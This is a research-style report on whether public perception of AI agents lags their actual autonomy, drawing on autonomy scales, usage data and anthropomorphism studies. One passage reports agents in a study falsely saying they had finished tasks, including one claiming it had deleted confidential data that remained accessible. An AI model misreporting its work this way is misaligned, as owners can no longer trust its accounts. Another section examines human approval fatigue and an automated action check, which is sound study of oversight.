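# Will public understanding of AI agents lag behind the agents in use?

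## What it would mean for public perception to lag

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or code, with limited human direction. Chat assistants, by contrast, act only in reply to a person's messages. They reached a mass public first, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced that ChatGPT could now do work on its own computer. Public perception lags if people still picture AI as a chat assistant after agents have become common.

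A traveller whose flight is cancelled can tell a chat assistant what has happened and get back a list of later flights, the refund rules and perhaps a draft message to the hotel. The traveller still has to choose a flight, book it, write to the hotel and move tomorrow's meeting. In *Technology is making travel even easier this summer* (2025), American Airlines announced a test of a chat assistant for customers whose flights were delayed or cancelled by bad weather.

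An agent with access to the traveller's email, calendar and payment card can read the airline's notice, check the alternatives against the calendar, book a seat, write to the hotel and move the meeting. The traveller may find out afterwards. Products that do some of this are already on sale. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, OpenAI lists travel arrangements and meetings among the jobs its agent can handle. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* most liked the things the agent does unprompted. However, United has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, as Stoltz (2026) reported in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*.

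A chat assistant and an agent could run on the same language model. They differ in access to tools, which lets an agent perform actions that a chat assistant only describes, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) put it in *Agents of Chaos*. A traveller who gets a bad suggestion from a chat assistant loses a minute reading it, while one whose agent makes a bad booking loses the fare.

### What makes a system an agent

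Computer scientists have defined agents in many ways. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven of these definitions and used them to develop an account that several later studies have adopted. They define an agent as a system capable of increasingly complex and impactful "goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control". It need not have beliefs or desires like a person's. Their account is based on four properties, and a system can have more or less of each.

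Autonomy is how far a system chooses its own steps, and sometimes its own sub-goals, without a person's approval. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) adds, citing earlier work, that an agent can act fast enough to take several consequential actions before any human notices. Efficacy is the power to change something, and it depends on the setting as well as the system. Software that executes a trade has more efficacy than software that recommends one. Goal complexity is how far a system can break a task into sub-goals, put them in order and revise the plan when circumstances change. Moving one seat requires little of this, while rearranging a disrupted trip with two hotels and a connecting train requires much more. Generality is the range of tasks a system can take on, and an airline's rebooking tool has hardly any.

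To measure autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from 0, where the system can act only as its user dictates, to 5, where it does everything without oversight. The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most here. At level 2, "partial" autonomy, the system handles a range of tasks, but the user has to stay engaged and be ready to take over. At level 3, "intermediate" autonomy, it does most of the work independently and needs the user only for critical decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated several well-known systems, including the three below.

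| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These ratings are two researchers' judgements, and the two language models are now old, but the comparison is still useful. From the chat assistant to the model with tools, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity each rise one level, while generality stays the same. A user who types requests on the same range of subjects into the same kind of box sees little on the screen to show that the system has changed.

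Autonomy is also easy to confuse with capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the competing criteria, defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without the user's involvement, and capability as how well it does on tests. A very capable system that asks permission at every step therefore has less autonomy than a weak one that runs unattended all night.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses a simpler scale, designed so that ordinary people could follow it in an experiment on blame. The scale is based on who sets the goal and who sets the means. If the traveller names the flight and tells the system to book it, the traveller has set both. If the traveller asks only to be in Denver by noon, the system sets the means. If the system decided by itself to move the trip to Thursday, it would have set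 the goal as well.

### Perceived agency and perceived experience

Psychologists use two terms to describe what people believe about these systems. Perceived agency is how far people believe a system can plan, pursue goals and control itself, whether or not it can. Perceived experience is how far people believe it can feel things such as pain or pleasure. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes the two as capacities to do and capacities to feel. People tend to credit a robot with moderate agency and little experience, a dog with the reverse, and a typical human with a lot of both.

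In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, participants thought of the AI systems they use in their own lives and rated, from 0 to 100, how far such systems can "make plans and work towards goals" and "exercise self-control". Two more questions covered pain and pleasure. The researchers averaged each pair into one score, so a person who answers 90 on planning and 10 on self-control gets the same agency score as a person who answers 50 to both, although their views of AI are quite different. The questions are also about what AI systems *can* do, so someone who has never heard of an agent on sale could still give a high answer.

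### Three things a person may not know

A person may not know that agents exist and are in use, how much they act on their own, or how they work. Someone who is right about one of these may still be wrong about another.

People can be affected by an automated system without knowing it exists, as happened at American Airlines. Since 2023 the airline has run software that predicts which passengers will miss a connection and moves them to another flight beforehand. *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?* (Elliott, 2026) describes how the newspaper columnist Marc Thiessen discovered this in August 2026, when the airline moved him, and complained in public that nobody had asked. Experienced flyers replied that he should stop complaining, because the system saves time. The software does one narrow job and would score low on generality, so it is a poor example of an AI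 agent. But it acts without approval on people who never chose to use it, and for three summers it drew little public complaint. A passenger who knew about the software could still misunderstand its autonomy, by assuming that it proposes a new flight and waits for approval.

Experts can make the opposite mistake and expect agents to be more autonomous than they are. Shapira and colleagues gave a group of agents their own email accounts, storage and nearly unrestricted use of a computer, and had twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks. The set-up activated each agent every thirty minutes so that it could pursue a goal unprompted. The agents rarely did so and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told one to act autonomously. This surprised the researchers, although they knew how agents work. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part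 of the pattern, though it persisted after repairs.

A person can know that agents exist and how autonomous they are, yet misunderstand how they work. In the same study, some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not; one said it had deleted confidential information that remained accessible. An owner who trusts such a message may know exactly how much freedom the agent has, but mistakes the message for a record from the mail server. The message is text produced by a language model, and it may not match what happened.

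The most important test of a lag is whether people know that agents act on their own. Having heard of AI agents is not enough, since a person may know only the name. Most people will never need to know how agents work, and someone with no idea what a language model is can still understand that the agent will spend money without checking first.

### Putting a number on the lag

Perception lag is the time between a level of autonomy becoming common in use and the public coming to recognise it. To measure it, a researcher has to choose a level of autonomy, a share of people that counts as common use and a share that counts as public recognition. The lag is then a subtraction:

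lag = date on which recognition crosses its threshold − date on which use crosses its threshold

Intermediate autonomy is a sensible choice, because in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings the model with tools reaches it and the chat assistant does not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only products with at least this much autonomy. A survey would need to describe the level in words, because answers about numbered levels would mostly reflect confusion about the scales. The Index equates intermediate autonomy with level 2 on another research group's scale, while Shapira and colleagues use "level 2" on yet another scale for agents that cannot reliably tell when to hand a task back.

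A survey might measure use by asking people whether, in the past month, an AI system had carried out most steps of a task for them and turned to them only for the important decisions. It might measure recognition by asking everyone which description fits AI products now on sale: they only answer questions; they can carry out most steps of a task and turn to a person for important decisions; or they do everything with no human oversight. People who choose the second description have recognised intermediate autonomy.

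This example shows how to calculate the lag, using invented figures from a survey taken every six months in an imaginary country. Use of AI agents counts as common when it reaches 20% of adults, and recognition counts as public when it reaches 50%.

| Survey date (invented) | Use | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year 1 | 8% | 14% |
| 1 July, year 1 | 16% | 19% |
| 1 January, year 2 | 24% | 26% |
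| 1 July, year 2 | 31% | 34% |
| 1 January, year 3 | 37% | 46% |
| 1 July, year 3 | 42% | 54% |

Use passes 20% halfway between the second and third surveys, around 1 October of year 1. Recognition passes 50% around 1 April of year 3, so the lag is eighteen months.

The length of the lag depends heavily on the thresholds. If 40% counted as public recognition, recognition would cross the threshold around 1 October of year 2 and the lag would shrink to twelve months. If use counted as common at 10%, with the recognition threshold back at 50%, the lag would grow to just over two years. Anyone who reports a lag should therefore fix the thresholds before looking at the data. Sampling error also affects the result. Recognition is rising by about 1.3 points a month near the 50% mark, so an error of three points shifts the crossing date by more than two months either way. If recognition has not yet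 crossed its threshold, the survey can give only a minimum lag, which in the example would be fifteen months at the start of year 3.

For the American Airlines case, the lag would run from the date the technology came into common use to the date half the travelling public recognised it. Neither date is known, so the three years between the launch in 2023 and the complaints of August 2026, a columnist's among them, do not measure the lag. No survey asked passengers what they knew, and the flyers who answered Thiessen evidently knew already.

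### When perception runs ahead or goes wrong in kind

The subtraction may not come out positive, because people can also over-attribute, believing that a system has more agency than its behaviour warrants. The word "robot" comes from a play in which the robots rebel, so people had a picture of machines with aims of their own long before anyone could build one. The industry's vocabulary may also encourage over-attribution. *Defining AI Agents* points out that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, so a person who takes "agent" to mean something that acts independently will credit today's products with too much autonomy. In the survey above, that person would choose the third description. The passenger who thinks the airline's software waits for approval makes the opposite mistake, under-attribution.

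A population can contain many people who underestimate AI agents and many who overestimate them, and an average would conceal this. The lag is therefore a hypothesis that evidence could count against. It fails if public recognition of agents crosses its threshold before use does. It is also weakened if most people who miss the middle description choose the third, which overstates what agents can do, because public beliefs would then be ahead of the products.

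Other errors are neither early nor late. Many laypeople believe that sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, already exists or will before 2030, according to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025). Experts agree that it does not exist now, so the formula has no date of common use to subtract. The belief can still distort measurements of beliefs about autonomy, because people in the paper's experiments who read that an AI was sentient also rated it as more autonomous. Perceived agency might therefore rise because companion chatbots talk convincingly about their feelings, even if the public had learned nothing new about agents.

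## How much deployed AI now acts on its own

Whether public understanding lags behind depends on how much autonomy people give AI systems in ordinary use, and capability tests are a poor guide to that. METR, which tests AI models' capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent ran. Even so, Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them.

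### Anthropic's measurements

The study used two sources of data. Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build on its models, showed single actions from thousands of customers but not how those actions fitted together. Claude Code showed whole sessions, but only from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software work. The researchers could not read the underlying records for privacy reasons, so a Claude model classified them.

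The researchers measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

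The median agent turn lasts 45 seconds, so its user is probably still looking at the screen when it ends. The longest turn in a thousand lasts about 45 minutes, and its user has probably gone off to do something else. Users with the most ambitious projects were leaving the agent alone for nearly twice as long that autumn, a change that would not have shown up in a study of typical turns.

The median may also have stayed flat because new users kept arriving. Beginners give the agent less freedom, so their arrival can offset the increase in each person's own turn length. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may also explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic also suspects that people returned from the holidays and switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

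Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn with no more supervision. Approvals are more direct evidence. By default, Claude Code at the time asked the user before each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40%. Some of the more experienced users had presumably come to trust the agent, while others may have discovered a setting they would have wanted from the start.

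Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic attributes this to their switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. These users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

Among the API customers, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the Claude model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

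### Bigger tasks and more agents at once

Later studies have counted what agents do as well as how long they run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each request set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. On Carro and Lagnado's scale, the user mostly sets the goal and leaves most decisions about how to reach it to the system. The study left out sessions without a user taking part, a substantial share of activity, so it probably understates how much the agent does alone.

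*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined requests to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. It used a model to estimate, from the text of each request, how long the work would have taken an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request worth eight hours or more of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The sample included only people who had let OpenAI train on their data. One large request was enough for a user to be counted, so most of these users' requests may still have been small.

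The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day. The total adds together agents working at the same time, so three agents running around the clock would make 72 hours. OpenAI's staff are unusual in having unlimited use, training and colleagues who build the product. Daily totals were much lower outside the company.

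*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. People in that position can check samples or final results, but can hardly check every step.

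Turn length may soon be of little use as a measure of autonomy. Anthropic's November 2026 guide, *Building always-on agents*, describes agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act. Such an agent might start working when an email arrives and stop two minutes later. Measured by turn length, this would count as very little autonomy, even though no person had asked for the work.

### A default that removes the approval step

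On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its paid individual plans and its Team plan. In this mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and the agent then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval of every action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users who had set a different default would keep it, while those who had never chosen one would get a notice and be switched to auto mode for new sessions.

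A default can therefore raise autonomy without the user deciding anything. In the February figures, people with hundreds of sessions still approved some actions by hand more often than not. A beginner who signed up in late August started without manual approval. In October Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on the same plans, which extends the change to people who don't write software.

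The change may have increased the agent's autonomy less than it appears to. Users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions already began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented, so they do read some of what it shows them.

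An experiment gives stronger evidence that people approve single actions without much thought. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. They worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to change the default. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people get used to clicking "yes".

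*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its settings indicate. By that standard, many Claude Code users had been running a fairly autonomous agent for months before August. The new default still changed what they saw. A request for approval shows even a user who barely reads it that the agent is about to act. Auto mode removes most of these requests, so the agent's autonomy increases and becomes harder to notice.

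### Agents for consumers

Until the autumn of 2026, most of this involved programmers and office workers. Then two companies with very large audiences began offering personal agents. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and *Introducing Muse* (2026) described it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". OpenAI introduced Dots later that month.

Dots are part of ChatGPT. They can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). At first only subscribers paying $100 a month could use them. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to its $20 plan and to users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. They are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, so an employee may have one without asking for it.

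OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises help "before you ask". In one of its examples, an agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The agent identified the goal and worked out the means without being asked. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature also need the user's approval. The agent's autonomy is close to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate level. Approval could be as much of a formality here as it was in Claude Code, although people may check a payment more carefully than a line of code.

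Muse has the larger published audience. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by 21 October. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that a quarter of them used it every day. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Muse is free unless people want heavier use or more advanced models, so it can reach people who wouldn't pay for an AI subscription.

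Ten million people is a lot for a six-week-old product, but it is only about 3% of the roughly 300 million adults in the two countries. Under 1% of those adults used Muse daily. Setting up an account is also a weak sign of use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data from the weeks after the launch, when more than 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and more than 3 million gave it at least one prompt. Roughly a million people therefore used it in a given week without prompting it. Some may have been reading about what it had done unprompted, and others may just have opened it to look around.

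Even with a generous allowance for Dots and smaller rivals, these figures put the use of personal agents well below 20% of adults, the threshold for common use in the worked example above. Use is growing fast enough that it could reach that threshold within a year or two, but the data cover only a few months, and much of the data comes from companies that benefit from reporting large numbers.

### Who meets an agent, and where

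Exposure at work is just as uneven. Johnston and colleagues compared three groups of OpenAI's customers and staff in June 2026. The first two rows of the table cover people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, and the last row covers only Codex users.

| Measure | Individual accounts | Organisations' accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
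| Codex's share of all text generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who ran two or more agents at once | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |

The first two rows differ so much because the few people who use an agent use it heavily. Fewer than 1% of individual users accounted for about a sixth of the text. The count of users is a better guide to public perception than the amount of output, since a person learns little from agents that run on someone else's account.

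Agent use also varies by profession. In companies where Johnston and colleagues knew people's job titles, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their AI text with Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average user in a legal team. An engineer who spends the day with an agent sees it open files, run into errors and try again, while a lawyer at the same firm may have only ever asked a chat assistant for a summary.

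All of these figures come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often answer their own questions. Independent figures on agent use at work are scarce, partly because user surveys often fail to separate agents from other uses of language models, as Stein points out in *How are AI agents used?* (2026).

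Because the companies' records are private, Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied the tools that developers publish for agents. These tools let agents do things like read a database or control a browser, and most large AI companies support a common standard for connecting them, the Model Context Protocol. Stein collected 177,436 such tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Some only let an agent read or analyse information, while others let it change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. The second kind grew from 27% to 65% of downloads, which Stein used as a measure of use. Total downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

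The download data, which come from a source the companies do not control, support their account of a shift towards action. They also confirm that the shift has been narrow, because software tools made up 90% of downloads and about half of the use was in the United States. Downloads only approximate use, since a developer may install a tool and never run it. The method also misses tools that companies build into their own apps.

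Tools tend to reach those apps later than they reach programmers. In December 2024, a developer published an unofficial tool that programmers could install to connect agents to Google Calendar. Anthropic added one to its Claude app in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August, eight months after the unofficial tool appeared.

In the week before 11 June 2026, 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT used at least one external tool, according to Johnston and colleagues. Many of these were probably simple web searches, which hardly make a system an agent. But a user who is used to waiting briefly while ChatGPT looks something up might not notice when it is making a booking instead.

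Agents also affect people who never open the app. In the February data, Anthropic found agents that sent meeting reminders to participants and sorted customer service requests with little human direction. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews with people who build or run agents, includes cases from insurance claims and human resources. According to Anthropic's summary of the findings, most such systems are simple and work under human supervision. Someone waiting for an insurance payment may still get a message that an agent drafted, with no way to tell how much of the decision a person made. They would truthfully answer no if a survey asked whether they had used an AI agent in the past month.

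## How people come to see goals and agency in a machine

Few people see the code or records that would show how much an AI system does on its own. Someone waiting for an insurance payment sees a message, and the owner of a personal agent sees a refund or a new calendar entry. People infer from such cues what kind of thing they are dealing with. According to *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, an influential theory holds that people make this inference about machines the same way they make it about each other. They can't directly observe another person's thoughts, so they start from what they know about themselves and other humans. When they do this with a machine, they may come to believe that it has a goal, has made a choice or feels something. Attributing human traits like these to something that is not human is called anthropomorphism.

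### Shapes that seem to have motives

A machine need not resemble a person much for people to see goals and agency in it. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The only instruction was to write down what happened. One woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but she too eventually called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people, and 19 of them told a connected story, typically one in which two men fight over a woman.

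A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers can't show that people do this unprompted, but they do show how closely viewers agreed. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 of the 36 used a word such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One was about a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another was about parents quarrelling over a child.

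Heider and Simmel then tried to work out which features of the film produced these readings. At several points a triangle and the door move together, and nothing in that moment shows which is moving the other. Every viewer took the triangle to be pushing or pulling the door. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, where the triangle moves by itself and the door never does. They argued that if the reverse had been true, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle. Viewers also tended to treat the shape that moved first as the cause when two shapes moved one after the other without touching.

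Once viewers had picked out a cause, they gave it a motive based on the surrounding events. For example, the disc's move into the house looked like hiding because the triangles were fighting outside.

If these cues work for software, it should matter who appears to move first. A person who types a request and gets a result has moved first and may see the software much as the viewers saw the door, whereas an agent that points out a price drop nobody asked about has moved first itself. Applying an experiment with cardboard shapes to software is a large extrapolation, and *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many later researchers used the same film. But the film had no faces or voices, so people can evidently see goals in things without them.

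### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) explained why it is often sensible to treat a machine as if it had goals. He considered someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could trace the machine's physical state, which Dennett called the physical stance. This would work in principle but take far too long. The player could instead take the design stance, using knowledge of the program and assuming that it runs as designed. But even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. The remaining option was the intentional stance, in which the player asks which move would be most rational, given the rules and the aim of winning.

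In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described how an observer can predict what a thing will do by deciding to treat it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The traveller from the earlier example can do this with a software travel agent. It has read the airline's notice and the calendar, and its goal is to get the traveller to Denver by noon, so it will probably book the early flight.

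Adopting the intentional stance does not commit anyone to believing that the machine is conscious. In the 1971 paper, Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic and said that people can switch at will, using the intentional stance to play against the computer and the physical stance to repair it. By 1981 he held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense, which many philosophers disputed. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people can think of a car as having "a mind of its own" while understanding that real mental states might require a brain. A survey respondent who agrees that AI can "make plans" could therefore be describing a useful way to predict it or expressing a belief about its inner life.

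Dennett's account also suggests that we can tell whether someone attributes too much or too little agency to a system from the predictions they get wrong. Someone who mentions a job interview to a chat assistant that can only reply, and expects it to get in touch the next day, attributes too much agency to it. If they expect an agent to suggest a flight and it buys one instead, they have attributed too little. Both errors are about behaviour, so they can be checked without deciding whether the system has a mind.

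Language strongly affects which goals people attribute to a person or machine. Dennett wrote in 1981 that the ability to express desires in words "opens the floodgates" of desire attribution. His example was an order for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Nobody could work out that someone wanted exactly this by watching them. A chat assistant produces sentences that name specific wishes, such as what it would love to hear or is happy to do all day long. When an agent moves a meeting without comment, its owner can infer its goal only from the moved meeting.

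### Agency and experience as separate beliefs

The split between perceived agency and perceived experience comes from a survey on a public website. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people. In each survey, respondents compared 13 characters, in all 78 possible pairs, on one of 18 capacities, such as the ability to feel pain. The characters included a baby, an adult man, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet.

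The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found two clusters, experience and agency. Experience contained 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Agency contained seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought, and accounted for 8%. Agency's share was small partly because the characters included only one robot and many living or once-living humans and animals, so respondents had many differences in feeling to rate.

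The clusters were linked to different moral judgements. Some respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). Answers about which character it would be more painful to harm correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). These correlations rest on only 13 characters. Later researchers have also found that one or three dimensions fit their data, according to the review in Pauketat and colleagues. In the three-dimensional version, agency divides into thinking and planning.

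Respondents saw God as having a great deal of agency but little capacity to feel. This matters for AI agents because it means people can accept that something plans and acts even if they don't think it feels anything.

### When people are likely to anthropomorphise

People do not treat every machine as if it had a mind. In *On seeing human*, a theoretical article, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors that explain when they do:

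- Elicited agent knowledge is what a person knows about humans and about themselves, once something in the machine brings it to mind. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's research.
- Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict the things one has to deal with. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which applies the theory to robots, adds that it grows when people are anxious about what a machine will do or have a lot riding on it.
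- Sociality motivation is the wish for company, which can lead people to find a companion in something that isn't human.

A chat assistant sounds human in almost every sentence, which encourages people to see goals and agency in it. Wanting someone to talk to may encourage some of them further. With an agent working in the background, the encouragement comes mainly from the owner's need to predict what it will do, and only if the owner feels that need.

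People's motives may also affect whether they attend to a mind's agency, such as having goals, or its experience, such as feeling pain. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, asked 77 Americans to imagine a government job dealing with an enemy country. Half had to predict what the country would do next, and half had to build a friendly relationship with it. They then ranked six mental capacities by how important each was for the job. Those who had to predict ranked the agency capacities as more important (an average rank of 2.40, where 1 is most important) than those who had to build a relationship (3.01).

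In a second experiment, 224 people divided an imaginary $100 million between task forces that would study the country's capacities. Those trying to predict the country gave about $66 million to the study of its agency, and those seeking its friendship gave about $60 million. The pattern was the same in a third experiment, which named China as the country. The differences are modest, and both groups put agency first in all three experiments. The participants were also thinking about countries, and they said what they would focus on rather than what they believed. Still, *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants* makes a similar argument about voice assistants: users who want company are more sensitive to signs of emotion and less sensitive to autonomy. If so, someone who uses AI mostly for company may be slow to notice how much it has begun to do.

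Effectance motivation also gives people less reason to see a mind in an agent that works well. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) found that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. Harris (2020) explains that people are more likely to see a mind in a machine that does not work as intended, because blaming the fault on its mind restores some sense of control. People may say that a printer hates them when it jams before a deadline, but they have little reason to talk that way about a printer that works. Similarly, an agent that books the right flight every time gives its owner little reason to think about what it is deciding.

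### An imaginary assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues tested directly how beliefs about autonomy and sentience affect each other. They began with three pilot studies of 374 American adults in total, recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. In the first, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience in their own words. They connected autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked capacities by how well they fitted each term. "Free will" ranked highly for both. In the third, the researchers used a sample of 150 people to test the descriptions for the main experiments.

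The four main experiments had 2,702 participants, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. All four were vignette experiments, which randomly assign people different short descriptions and compare their reactions. Every participant read about Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently of others. When a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, it turned itself on, dropped its calculations and chose to read about wind and heat. The version without autonomy could not turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The sentient Corion had moods and emotions and felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the version without sentience felt nothing. All participants then read the same account of Corion's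 working day, in which it got the blame for a mistake and had to work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

The first experiment compared the autonomous Corion with the non-autonomous one (254 people), and the second compared the sentient Corion with the non-sentient one (256 people). The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

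| Reaction | Effect of describing Corion as autonomous | Effect of describing Corion as sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Perceived sentience | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Perceived mind in general | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Belief that AI may do harm | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Belief that AI deserves good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Belief that fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
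| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.30 |

People who read that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who read that it had none. Neither description mentioned whether it could act independently. Reading that Corion was autonomous had a smaller effect on its perceived sentience, raising it by about 30 points. The pilot studies suggest this difference may arise because people think of free will as part of being sentient but don't think autonomy requires feeling pain or pleasure.

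The third experiment (741 people) and the fourth (1,451) combined the two descriptions, so that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth also dropped the words "autonomy" and "sentience" in case the labels were influencing people. Describing Corion as sentient still raised its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience, but both effects were small. Setting aside the effect of the other description, the sentience description accounted for 5% of the variation in perceived autonomy in the third experiment and 4% in the fourth. The autonomy description accounted for about 2% of the variation in perceived sentience in each experiment, and for 73% and 62% of the variation in perceived autonomy, respectively.

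So people who know how much a system does on its own mostly rely on that knowledge. People without it guess from signs of feeling, as in the second experiment. Most users of a chat assistant are closer to this second group, because they can see how the assistant talks but have no description of what it can do without being asked.

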